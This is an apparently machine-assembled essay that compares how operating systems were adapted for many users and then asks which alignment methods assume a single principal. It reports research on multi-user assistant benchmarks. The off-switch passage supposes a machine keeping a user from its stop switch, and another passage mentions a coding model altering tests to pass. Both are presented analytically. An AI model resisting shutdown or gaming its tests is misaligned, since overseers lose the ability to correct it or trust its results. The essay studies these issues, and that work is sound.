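Intel's processors had offered the necessary pages and separate modes since 1985, but old software relied on the gaps. Closing them would have broken many 16-bit Windows programs, which passed one another the addresses of data, and many DOS programs, which operated devices directly. Adding an owner to each file record would have achieved little on its own, because a program that can operate the disk directly can ignore the record. Microsoft also wanted Windows 95 to run in 4 megabytes of memory, whereas the first version of Windows NT needed 12.

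Microsoft began NT as a separate system in 1988. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT* lists US government security requirements among NT's goals, including audit records and limits on the resources each user could use. According to Microsoft, the processor stopped ordinary programs in NT from accessing the hardware or the operating system's memory. NT also attached a user's identity to every running program, and its new file system stored an access control list with each file.

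According to ITPro Today's *Windows NT Architecture, Part 1*, Microsoft built support for DOS, Windows 3.x and two other systems into Windows NT so that their users could move to it. Microsoft describes one layer that imitated DOS and another that imitated Windows 3.1. A 16-bit Windows program could run in its own memory or, as before, share memory with other old programs. Programs that shared memory could still crash one another, but they could no longer bring down the rest of the machine.

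NT's layers gave it "partial compatibility only", according to *Case Study WindowsNT*, a set of University of Cambridge lecture notes. Some programs, including many games, operated devices directly, which NT had to prevent.

The two lines ran side by side for eight years. *Windows Operating System Internals* (Solomon, Russinovich and Polze) dates the first release of NT to July 1993 and that of Windows XP, which replaced both lines, to August 2001.

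Even then, many applications were still written for a single user who could change any folder, so the XP setup program made the accounts it created administrators, with the right to change almost anything. Microsoft didn't tighten this until Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007. When an old program tried to write to a protected folder, Vista silently redirected the change to a private copy for that user. The new kernel had been able to keep users apart since 1993, but most home users didn't benefit until Vista added this layer 14 years later.

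### Mac OS, Copland and Mac OS X

The Macintosh of 1984 also ran one program at a time. Apple later let several run together, but the system relied on each program to release the processor, and one that never did froze the machine. The programs also shared memory with the system. They read and changed the system's data at fixed addresses, and add-ons replaced parts of the system while it ran. Apple could not protect that memory without breaking these programs and add-ons.

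In the mid-1990s Apple tried to solve this with Copland, which combined a new protected kernel with the old programming interface. The code that drew windows and menus could serve only one program at a time, so Copland kept all programs with windows in one shared area of memory. Only background services got their own protected memory, so a user's word processor could still have crashed the spreadsheet. Apple cancelled Copland in August 1996, after long delays.

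Copland's design shows how much protection Apple was willing to give up to keep old programs running. Its failure doesn't prove that the old Mac OS was beyond repair, because managers kept adding features and teams struggled to fit their parts together, which can make any large project fail.

Apple then agreed to buy NeXT, which had a finished system that combined Unix with a kernel called Mach. It already gave each program separate memory and each file an owner, so Apple could replace the foundations of its own system with an older design instead of inventing one. Apple's first plan required developers to rewrite their programs. Large software companies objected, and in 1998 Apple offered them Carbon, a version of the old programming interface without the requests that depended on shared memory or direct access to the hardware. Developers could then revise their programs instead of rewriting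 them.

Programs that nobody revised ran in Classic, which ran a complete copy of Mac OS 9 as a single program inside Mac OS X. A crash in one of these programs could take down everything in Classic but nothing outside it. Apple released Mac OS X in March 2001 and dropped Classic in 2007. In 2019 it dropped support for all 32-bit programs, which ended Carbon too. Both layers helped users move to the new system, but Apple maintained them only for a time.

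### Linux on many processors

Linux, a free system modelled on Unix, already kept users and programs apart, but its kernel was written for a single processor. If two processors had run kernel code at once, they could have changed the same data at the same time. In 1996 the developers added a layer, the big kernel lock, that kept the single-processor assumption valid by letting only one processor run kernel code at a time. Any other processor that needed to run kernel code had to wait.

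The developers then shortened the queue by giving one part of the kernel after another its own lock. Corbet (2010), in *The BKL end game*, describes this as tedious work that required a fairly deep understanding of the code and that few people were willing to do. It was difficult partly because a program could take the big lock twice without blocking itself, and the kernel released the lock automatically whenever its holder went to sleep. Ordinary locks have neither property, so developers had to check whether each piece of code relied on either one. In March 2010, 148 modules still used the big lock, most of them drivers. Bergmann (2011), in *BKL*, removed what was left. *What's New in Linux 2.6.39* announced the lock's removal that spring, 15 years after its introduction.

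Meanwhile, chip makers had begun to put many cores, each in effect a processor, into one machine. Some researchers thought traditional kernels would not scale to so many cores and proposed new ones, such as Barrelfish and Corey. In *An Analysis of Linux Scalability to Many Cores*, Boyd-Wickizer, Clements and colleagues (2010) tested whether Linux would scale on a 48-core machine. Corey had come from the same MIT group, so they were also checking the case for their own earlier design.

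They ran seven applications that were known to scale badly or heavily used the kernel. For each one, they found the bottleneck, fixed it and ran the application again. They stopped when the remaining bottleneck was in the hardware or when fixing it would have required a substantial change to the application.

Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues found that Exim, a mail server, handled 10,000 messages a second on 40 cores but only 4,000 on 48. With 48 cores, the kernel was spending 35 percent of its measured time in a routine that looks up which file system a file is on. The routine takes a lock, reads a table and releases the lock. Reading the table is quick, but when many cores are waiting, passing the lock from one to the next can take thousands of processor cycles. The table rarely changes, so the researchers gave each core its own copy and had the kernel discard the copies when the table changed.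 Exim then handled 11,705 messages a second on 48 cores.

The next problem was reference counts, which record how many users an item in memory has so that the kernel can free the item when the count reaches zero. Every core that opened or closed a file had to update the same number, and the updates also slowed other cores' access to memory. The remedy was called a sloppy counter.

1. Each core keeps a few spare references to the item.
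2. A core that needs a reference takes one of its own spares, without touching the shared number.
3. When it has finished, it puts the reference back among its spares.
4. Only when someone wants to delete the item does the kernel collect the spares and work out the true count.

"An Analysis of Linux Scalability to Many Cores" describes 16 patches, which changed 3,002 lines in the kernel and 60 in the applications. After these changes, the kernel did not limit any of the seven applications. The paper concludes, with a warning that this is speculative, that scalability gives no reason to abandon traditional kernels "just yet".

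The test covered only 48 cores and kept files in memory to avoid waiting for disks, and the team listed the handling of a program's address space as an impending problem. Two years later, three of them worked on that problem using 80 cores. Linux used one lock for each program's memory map, which created a bottleneck. Removing it took what Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues call "a new design" on their project page, including a new kind of data structure. The new design made three applications 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast. But it changed only one component of Linux, and the programs running on top did not have to change.

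Kernel developers were unimpressed by the 2010 paper. They agreed that patches were enough, but disagreed about who deserved the credit. Tso (2010), in *Re: Kernel Scalability to 48 cores*, replied that commercial systems had long used these techniques and that developers had first applied them to Linux about a decade earlier. Tso said the work had paused because Linux was good enough and making it scale further "has costs". For that reason, the main version of Linux had not taken in every change that the manufacturer SGI had made for machines with 512 or 1,024 processors. Another developer, Andi Kleen, complained that academics published such papers without caring about getting anything fixed. Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues had credited most of Linux's scalability to its developers.

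### Python's global interpreter lock

Python's standard interpreter, the program that runs Python code, has a similar lock. A program can have several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. Real Python's *What Is the Python Global Interpreter Lock (GIL)?* explains that the lock lets only one thread control the interpreter at a time, and traces it to reference counts. Suppose three parts of a program use a list, so its reference count is 3, and two threads start using it at the same moment. Both may read 3 and write 4, when the right count is 5. The count would then reach zero too early, and Python would free memory that the program is still using.

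People have tried to remove CPython's global interpreter lock since 1996, according to The Real Python Podcast's *Episode 303*. In *PEP 703 (Making the Global Interpreter Lock Optional in CPython) acceptance*, the Python Steering Council approved the current attempt, proposed by Sam Gross, in 2023, but it didn't guarantee success and kept the option of reversing course. *PEP 779* (Wouters, Page and Gross, 2025) describes three phases, in which the version without the lock is first experimental, then supported but optional, and finally the default.

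To do this, the developers used finer locks, replaced the interpreter's memory allocator, and changed how it counts references. Usually one thread owns an object and can update its count quickly, while other threads use a slower method. For a few heavily shared kinds of object, each thread keeps its own count, and the interpreter adds the counts up only when it needs a total. This method is similar to the sloppy counter in Linux.

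Programs that use only one thread run slower and use more memory without Python's global interpreter lock, and they gain nothing. The Python 3.13 documentation put the average slowdown at about 40 percent, largely because the developers had switched off an optimisation that was not yet safe without the lock. The current documentation gives 1 to 8 percent, depending on the machine. In early 2025 the version without the lock used 15 to 20 percent more memory.

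Most code written in Python runs as before, but extensions may not be safe without the lock. These add-on modules are usually written in C for speed, and their programmers could assume that no other thread would interfere while their code held the lock. If a program loads even one extension that is not marked as ready, the interpreter prints a warning and turns the lock back on for the whole program.

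In June 2025 the Python Steering Council's announcement *PEP 779* removed the experimental label from the lock-free version of Python, starting with 3.14, but left open whether that version would ever become the default. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, added a stable interface that lets one compiled extension work with successive versions of lock-free Python, though according to its release notes adopting it "usually requires some non-trivial changes to the source code". The macOS installer now includes the lock-free version by default, but the ordinary version still has the lock.

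Work on the design continues. Core Dispatch (2026), a digest of Python development, lists an August proposal for a model of safe parallel Python. Marr (2026), in *Python Killed by Incremental Improvements?*, grants that lock-free Python is a major improvement but questions whether a series of such steps is entirely beneficial.

### CP-67 and CMS

In the 1960s, IBM researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of whom had worked on CTSS, found a way to serve many users with a system written for one. Their control program, CP-67, gave each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves like a real one. Most users ran CMS inside their virtual machines. CMS was a small single-user system with no means of protecting users from one another.

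CP-67 ran each copy of CMS in the processor's restricted mode. Ordinary instructions ran at full speed on the real processor. When CMS issued an instruction to start a disk or change the memory settings, the processor trapped to CP-67. CP-67 carried out the operation on that user's share of the equipment and then resumed CMS, which could not detect that it was sharing the machine.

IBM's official time-sharing system for the same computer, TSS/360, was a new design on a much larger scale. It was late, slow and unreliable, and IBM gave up on it in the early 1970s, while descendants of CP-67 are still on sale.

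Like CTSS, the wrapper needed a computer with hardware for translating addresses. It also added overhead. Every device operation caused a trap, and CP-67 had to rewrite the device's list of commands, replacing each simulated address with a real one. Each user also needed memory for a copy of CMS. To save time, the developers changed CMS to call the control program directly for some services. By the time of CP-67's successor, VM/370, CMS no longer ran on a bare machine, so CMS and the control program had in effect become one system.

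Sharing files was the bigger problem. CMS read a disk's list of files into memory and wrote the list back after making changes. If two users could write to the same disk, the second to finish overwrote the first one's list and could ruin the disk. This was a larger version of the accident with the CTSS editor. Usually, therefore, only one user was allowed to write to each disk. To give a colleague a file, a user sent it to a simulated card punch, and it arrived in the colleague's simulated card reader.

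This suited people who worked mostly alone. In the late 1980s IBM added another layer, a shared file system in which one virtual machine stored files for many users and checked each request against their permissions. CMS needed new code to use it.

### Replicated state machines

A virtual machine makes one computer look like many. In a replicated state machine, several computers run copies of the same program and together look to users like one computer that rarely fails. The program must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs in the same order always produce the same results.

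Suppose the travel budget is $500. Ana's command adds $100, and Ben's raises the total by 10 percent. The result is $660 if Ana's command runs first and $650 if Ben's does. The nodes therefore use a consensus protocol to agree on a numbered list of commands, and each node carries them out in order. The program needs no code for networks, crashes or voting, and it can still assume that it runs on one machine and receives one request at a time.

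However, few ordinary programs are fully deterministic. If a program reads the clock or picks a random number, each copy gets a different answer, so one node has to do this and put the result in the list as an input for every copy. Threads cause more trouble because their relative timing can vary from run to run.

VMware, which makes virtual-machine software, met this problem when it combined the two kinds of wrapper. From 2009 its product could keep a virtual machine in step with a backup copy by replaying the same inputs on both, with no changes to the programs inside. But this worked only for virtual machines with one processor, because a record of inputs doesn't capture the order in which two processors reach the same memory. In 2015 VMware raised the limit to four processors by replacing replay with a method that copies changes in memory to the backup.

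Even when a program is suited to replication, users have to accept that a majority protocol adds delays and sometimes refuses requests. Five nodes all do the same work, so they are no faster than one. They also run the same program, so a command that crashes one copy can crash them all.

### A pattern, and the cases that strain it

The tests for a patch, a layer and a redesign give these results.

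| Case | New demand | Did old programs still run? | What people lost | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows 95 to NT | Separate users' files and contain crashes | Mostly, inside a layer | Direct control of devices and memory | Redesign |
| Mac OS to Mac OS X | Contain crashes | Inside Classic, or after revision | Shared memory and changes to the running system | Redesign |
| Linux on many cores | More work per second | Yes | Nothing, except for drivers that used the old lock | Patches |
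| Python without its lock | More work per second | Python code mostly; many extensions need changes | The lock's protection, for extension writers | Patches for Python code, redesign for parts of the interpreter and many extensions |
| CP-67 and CMS | Separate users | Yes | Nothing, but sharing was awkward | Layer |
| Replicated state machines | Survive crashes | Yes, if deterministic | Some speed, and answers from nodes cut off from the majority | Layer |

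The size of the change seems at first to depend on the kind of demand. A patch was enough when people wanted only higher throughput (more work per second), and a wrapper was enough when users shared little. Engineers replaced the system when a change in authority, sharing or failure altered its guarantees.

Python fits the first part of this less well. Its users also wanted only throughput, yet the change has been far more disruptive than the one in Linux. Nearly all the code that depended on the Linux lock was in Linux itself, where the developers could find and change it. Python's lock also protected extensions that thousands of separate projects maintain. Speeding up a system can therefore break code that relies on a guarantee nobody meant to give, and repair is much harder when people outside the team maintain that code.

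Replicated state machines are an exception to the rule about sharing. Their users share the same data, and machines fail, yet a wrapper works because something outside the program can recreate the condition that the program assumes. CP-67 gave each copy of CMS a virtual machine to itself, and an agreed list of commands lets every copy of a replicated program run the same commands in the same order. Neither wrapper requires a decision about whose wishes should prevail.

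Windows needed more than a wrapper because DOS let any program read or change anything on the disk, while NT had to keep some programs out of some files. Microsoft could give each old program its own emulated DOS environment, but it couldn't give all of them unrestricted access to the same disk and also protect each user's files from other users.

A change in authority does not always lead to replacement, though. Honeywell's mandatory access controls fitted into the permissions and checks that Multics already had, while FAT had no field even for a file's owner.

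Part of the pattern is also true by definition. If withdrawing a promise is enough to make a change a redesign, redesigns will appear where promises changed. The more informative finding is that users kept most of their old application programs in all six cases, including the two where engineers replaced the underlying system.

### Which cases people remember

The six cases here were chosen for their different outcomes, so they cannot show how often dropping an assumption leads to a redesign. Counting famous cases would overstate how often systems are replaced, because replacements are easier to remember. Windows XP and Mac OS X had launch dates and advertising, while the big kernel lock was removed over 15 years, through work that Corbet thought few people wanted to do. Tso complained that researchers had overlooked years of similar work in industry because nobody had published it in academic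 venues.

News reports can add to the bias. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported the 48-core study under a headline saying Linux might need a rewrite, although the summary said Linux should keep up with new chips for at least several years.

The most successful designs may be missing from the record, because nobody had a reason to write about a program that needed no change when a second user or processor was added. This makes redesign look more common than it was. Some failures are also hard to find, since companies that patched an unsuitable system until their customers left seldom published an account of it, and so patching looks safer than it was. Copland's failure is well documented because Apple was famous and survived.

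## Which parts of current alignment methods assume a single principal?

When engineers adapted single-user software for many users, how much they had to replace depended partly on where the software assumed a single user. CP-67 could give each user a virtual machine running CMS, whereas Microsoft had to replace the FAT file system. Alignment methods also assume a single principal (in the economic sense, the person on whose behalf a system acts) in different places, including the format of the training data, the reward and the definition of the goal.

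### One user role in chat data

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show who wrote each part. Yang and colleagues describe the usual format as having three roles: system (for standing instructions), user and assistant. Some formats add a developer role, but none of the interfaces they evaluated had separate roles for different end users. If Ana and Ben share an assistant, the application has to put both people's messages in the user role, with the sender's name in front of each.

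Unlike the sender's name in Lampson's scheme, these names are ordinary text. Ben can type a line that begins with Ana's name, and unless the application detects this, the model can't reliably identify who wrote the line.

Yang and colleagues also show what a format with one role per user would look like. Existing conversations would fit it as the single-user case, so the format needs only a small change, but developers would have to collect or write training conversations with several users.

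Separate roles would tell the model who wants what, but not what to do when two users want different things. For one principal, the model should choose the action *a* with the highest utility *u*(*a*), a number for how well the action serves that person. For *N* users, Yang and colleagues replace this with

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*),

where *U*ᵢ is the utility for user *i* and *w*ᵢ is that user's weight. The model may choose only actions that respect the rules on authority and confidentiality. With one user, the sum reduces to the old objective, so the mathematics extends easily. But someone has to set the weights and write the rules, and ordinary chat data contains neither.

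### One reward in RLHF

RLHF merges the judgments of its labellers, the people who compare answers, when developers fit the reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r*(X) is the reward for answer X, the probability that a labeller prefers X to Y is

P(X over Y) = e^*r*(X) / (e^*r*(X) + e^*r*(Y)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as X's reward increases relative to the other. The formula describes someone with fixed preferences who sometimes chooses inconsistently, especially when two answers are close in value.

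Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y and 40% prefer Y to X. The formula fits this if

*r*(X) − *r*(Y) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The reward gap between X and Y would be the same whether everyone slightly preferred X and chose it 60% of the time, or 40% of people firmly wanted Y and the rest chose X. A system that maximises reward always gives X in both cases. This suits everyone in the first case, but in the second, 40% of people never get what they want.

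In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, so it doesn't simply maximise reward. If the model began by giving X and Y equally often and the penalty has strength β, its best policy is to give X e^(0.41/β) times as often as Y, where 0.41 is the difference between their rewards. It gives X 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Developers choose β to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward, not to divide answers fairly among people who disagree.

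*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. It proves that when there is hidden context, the learned reward ranks answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would, by the share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

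The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted average share match its real one, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. An answer's predicted share rises with its reward, so the answer with the highest real share gets the highest reward.

Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Average |
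| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest average win rate. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's, and A's about 1.24 above C's. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It gives each answer only one number, so it can't reproduce all three comparisons and matches the average win rates instead.

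B is a defensible choice, since two of the five people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The problem is that nobody chose RLHF's rule for aggregating preferences. Developers adopted a formula for modeling inconsistent choices, and it also acts as a voting rule.

Under this rule, including C changes whether A or B wins, even though nobody ranks C first. If the labellers had never seen C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. Labellers can also gain by lying. The voting version gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so B scores 7, A scores 6 and C scores 2. If two of A's three supporters falsely rank C above B, A still scores 6, but B drops to 5 and C rises to 4, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory, not from evidence that labellers behave this way. A real labeller would also have to guess how the others will vote.

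Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about it and 20% gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units. But four out of five comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

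A better way of fitting the reward cannot always correct this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons are sometimes not enough to rank answers by their average benefit, so a developer who wants that ranking needs another kind of data. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because people with the most extreme views would gain influence.

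None of this matters if people differ only by random noise that affects every answer alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the learned reward then normally ranks answers by average benefit, as developers want. Assuming one principal therefore does little harm when labellers check arithmetic, for example, but much more when they judge political answers.

They also tested a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They used a public data set in which half the comparisons reward the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, and didn't tell the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases, and a model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so in 13%. The second model recognised helpful answers with 66% accuracy,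 compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, but the experiment shows that developers can drop the single score and keep the comparison data. Judging by the bottom of the range is also a way of settling disagreements, but developers choose it knowingly.

### One human in an assistance game

In the standard assistance game, one human and a machine both try to maximise the human's reward, but the machine isn't told what that reward is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes assistance games as cooperative games in which the machine infers the person's preferences from limited signals and each side may know things the other doesn't.

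The inference could work for several people. If each choice is labeled as Ana's or Ben's, the machine can estimate a separate reward for each of them. If it attributes all the choices to one person, it will treat Ana and Ben's disagreement as that person's inconsistency, as the Bradley–Terry formula does.

The argument for leaving a human in control is harder to extend to many principals. In one version, the off-switch game, the machine can either carry out a plan at once or announce it and give the human a chance to switch the machine off. Suppose that, by the machine's estimate, the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human knows whether the plan is good and stops it only if it is bad, waiting is worth 6 on average. The machine therefore does better by its own objective if it lets the human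 switch it off.

Now suppose the machine maximises the sum of Ana's and Ben's rewards, but only Ben can reach the switch. A plan gives Ana a reward of 10 and Ben a reward of -2. Ben will stop it, even though it would raise the total by 8. If the machine assigns high probability to these figures, it maximises the expected total by keeping Ben away from the switch. The original argument works only if the person at the switch is also the person whose reward the machine is maximising, which is true by definition when there is only one human. With two, the machine loses its incentive to obey unless someone designs a way of controlling the switch that reflects both people's interests.

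### One operator who can stop the system

A corrigible system doesn't resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. The idea normally involves an operator with the right to do both. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* uses the broader term "control" for people's ability to keep or regain command of a situation when the normal ways of understanding and instructing the system have failed. Its example is pulling the plug, which has to override every other instruction.

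When a system has several operators, its designers have to decide who counts as one, so they need the security sense of "principal", the person on whose authority the system acts. Access control already provides much of what they need for stopping the system, which requires verified identities and a list of people who may stop it. If any one of those people can stop it, they can act in an emergency without first agreeing, but one person can then halt everybody's work. If a majority has to agree, the stop may come too late. Both rules are easy to build and don't require a new theory of corrigibility.

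Corrections are harder because they can conflict. Ana may want the assistant to spend the travel budget more cautiously, while Ben wants it to be less cautious. A system that accepts every authorised correction will switch back and forth between them, and access control has no rule for choosing. A sole operator can also change course, but then the system should clearly follow the latest instruction.

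### Interpretability, honesty and reward gaming

Some alignment work, such as interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers, appears not to depend on the number of principals. For example, whether a model has detected that it is being tested is a question of fact, and the answer is the same whoever asks. Interpretability tools would need little change even if the model had a thousand principals.

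LaCroix argues that developers and companies have privileged access to a system's design, its data and the means of interpreting them, while the people affected by the system often can't inspect it or challenge its decisions. A tool that only the developer can use makes the system more transparent to the developer but may not help anyone else. Giving other people access wouldn't require redesigning the tool.

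Honesty requirements only partly assume a single principal. A rule against stating falsehoods applies in the same way to any number of listeners, but an assistant that serves one person should normally also volunteer whatever that person would want to know. With several users, developers would have to specify to whom the assistant owes this second duty. An assistant that serves both an engineer and the head of personnel, for example, may know about planned salary cuts that the engineer would very much like to hear about but has no right to. Yang and colleagues point out that a shared assistant may see more than any of its users and has to decide what it may disclose and to whom. It can truthfully say that it isn't free to discuss the matter, though even that may reveal something.

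Reward gaming occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. If a coding model passes its tests by altering them, the engineer, the employer and the customer will all regard this as cheating, so a monitor that detects such tampering works for any of them. In other cases, whether a system has gamed its reward depends on whose purpose the reward was supposed to serve. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes an imaginary developer called Mark, whose recommendation system maximises the time people spend on a social network. It also makes politics more polarised, and Mark doesn't change it. The system has done its job from Mark's point of view, but a user who wanted to be well informed could say that it has gamed a poor measure of what users want.

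Robustness research and methods for supervising a model on tasks too hard for people to check similarly depend only in part on who the principal is. Researchers can study whether a model's behaviour changes in new situations without asking whom it serves, but they need someone's standard to decide whether a change is a failure. In many cases everyone's standard is the same. For example, no legitimate principal wants an assistant that deletes files at random.

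### Is one operator the right place to start?

*ARCHES*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, classifies the delegation of tasks to AI systems by the number of humans and the number of systems. Single/single delegation involves one human and one system, multi/single involves several humans and one system, and so on up to multi/multi. Critch and Krueger found that most technical work on catastrophic risk had concentrated on single/single delegation.

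Critch took this further in a later overview of research areas, arguing that aligning one system with one person is not enough to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He scored each area out of ten for how much it helps prevent such a catastrophe, and called the scores "entirely subjective". He gave 1 to preference learning, the field that includes reward models, and 7 to computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can make decisions for groups.

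He gave the low score because he thought companies would use preference learning mainly to sell products, and that progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. His reason was not that preference learning fails when there are several people. He also opposed leaving questions of group choice for future AI systems to answer, because people who hadn't worked on those questions would find it harder to tell whether the answers were reasonable.

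Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* defines alignment for a single operator and leaves out the question of which goals are right. He argued that broader definitions bring in problems that are much less urgent and "likely to involve totally different techniques". His definition concerns what a system is trying to do, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is still aligned.

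In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano explained why he considered this problem urgent. He said that if machines come to do almost all important work, a failure of alignment would be like having ten bad employees for every human, and people might be unable to take the work back. He estimated that the risk of such a failure made the future 10 to 20 percent worse on average. He also worried about how AI might change what people want and how they decide together, but treated this as a separate risk.

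One argument for Christiano's order of work is that a system that won't reliably do what one person asks can't reliably carry out a decision made by a thousand people, however fair their procedure. Companies and governments could also use methods designed for one operator by putting a board or a ministry in the operator's place. People whose assistants each serve one person could still settle their differences through contracts and votes.

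Critch accepts part of this, calling single/single work "a good first step" towards understanding cases with many people and many systems. But he objects that researchers may never get to the next step. He compares them to those who developed more capable AI as a step towards useful applications and gave too little thought to safety until late. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about what deserves attention first, and neither claims that methods for one operator would have to be thrown away. In Critch's overview, the label "single/single" refers only to the simplest setting in which a research area applies. He also gives this label to interpretability. He scores interpretability at 8, partly because institutions that can see into one another's AI systems may find it easier to cooperate.

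RLHF doesn't fit neatly into Christiano's division, though. His definition leaves open whose wishes count. Developers normally use RLHF with many labellers instead of one operator, and training resolves the labellers' conflicts by Borda count before anyone has discussed them. A developer who wanted to keep the two problems separate would have to resolve those conflicts outside the reward model, for example by recording who made each comparison.

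Korinek and Balwit make nearly the same distinction as Christiano but give more weight to society's goals. They call a system directly aligned if its goals match its operator's, and socially aligned if they match those of society, including everyone the system affects. Mark's system is directly but not socially aligned. They contrast it with one built by Ted, who wants to screen job applicants without racial bias and removes race from the data. The system is still biased because it uses proxies for race, such as names and addresses. Ted needs a better technical method, but that wouldn't solve the problem with Mark's system, which already does what he wants.

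Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three tasks: working out what the principal wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. Having many principals mostly affects the first task. Korinek and Balwit think a complete ranking of outcomes for a whole society is unattainable in practice. They expect people to agree on only part of such a ranking, and they rely on laws, social norms, markets and the design of systems to enforce that part.

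LaCroix goes furthest in rejecting accounts of alignment that don't say whom a system is aligned with. Misalignment can come from a poor objective, unequal information or conflicts among principals, and fixing one of these doesn't fix the others. A system may therefore suit the company that runs it and still harm the people it affects. On this account, alignment is easiest for systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because its goal is precise and few people have a direct stake in it. As systems become more general and more people depend on them, LaCroix expects alignment to become less a matter of engineering and more one of governance, meaning institutions that decide whose interests count and let people contest the result.

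This is an argument about what alignment is, and LaCroix presents it as a complement to technical work. It doesn't establish that any particular method will fail with more principals. LaCroix also considers the proposal that people who disagree about values could agree on a fair procedure for choosing a system's goals, and replies that this would not be enough. The system might still pursue a poor approximation of the chosen goals, and people might be unable to check. Christiano wanted to solve these same problems first, but for one operator's wishes rather than the outcome of a procedure.

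## How do models trained for one user behave when several give instructions?

People already use chat models in shared workspaces and group chats. If training for one user causes trouble there, much of that trouble should disappear when only one person gives instructions. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models with several users, then reran the tests on four of those models with one user.

### Three tasks for 26 models

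The first task uses conflicting instructions. In one example, a chief executive tells the model to halt work on a new product, while an engineer tells it to continue. Every user has a numerical rank, and the higher rank wins a conflict. The score for choosing which requests to accept is

*F*₁ = 2 × (requests rightly accepted) / (requests accepted + requests that deserved acceptance).

If a model should accept four requests but accepts only three of them, plus one it should have refused, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 75%. A second score measures whether the output obeys the instructions that should take priority, including conditions a program can check, such as a word limit.

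In the access-control task, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people allowed to see it. Simulated users with and without permission make requests over several rounds, and in some versions the unauthorised ones lie about who they are. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing secret, and the usefulness score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for. In the third task, the model must find a meeting time that suits everyone whose attendance is required. In half the scenarios, it gets everyone's availability at the start, and in the other half it has to ask.

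GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest average across the five scores, at 90.5. Llama 3 8B, a small and much older model, had the lowest, at 41.8. Scheduling was the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 failed at one meeting in five.

The access-control scores for privacy and usefulness are more informative together, because a model that refuses everybody would score perfectly on privacy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, so it turned away or failed about four in ten people who had permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97.5 for usefulness but 77.3 for privacy. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both, so the two goals are compatible, at least in these scenarios. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

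### Are several users the cause?

Models that score low with several users might score just as low with one, because the tasks themselves are hard. To check, Yang and colleagues removed the other users from the same scenarios and ran four models again. Each cell in the table gives the score with several users, then the score with one. The meeting figures are for scenarios that give availability at the start.

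| Model | Obeying instructions in conflict scenarios | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 → 66.5 | 78.3 → 89.6 | 97.4 → 100.0 | 66.4 → 89.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 → 77.7 | 100.0 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 99.5 | 63.0 → 94.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.7 → 55.5 | 98.2 → 94.0 | 55.1 → 63.4 | 50.0 → 76.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 → 71.2 | 96.9 → 88.5 | 89.6 → 98.8 | 68.9 → 90.3 |

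In the instruction task, each model received only a top-ranking user's request, with no other user contradicting it. This helped the two weaker models, but GPT-5.2 did no better and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

That result casts doubt on a more striking finding, that nearly every model obeyed instructions less well in scenarios where users conflicted than in those where they agreed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap was about 17 points. But it was still about 21 points when the model received one user's request at a time from each kind of scenario, so the conflict scenarios apparently contain harder instructions. With one request at a time, the gap shrank from about 18 points to 6 for GPT-4o mini and disappeared for Qwen3-30B, so conflict between users probably did cause some of their errors.

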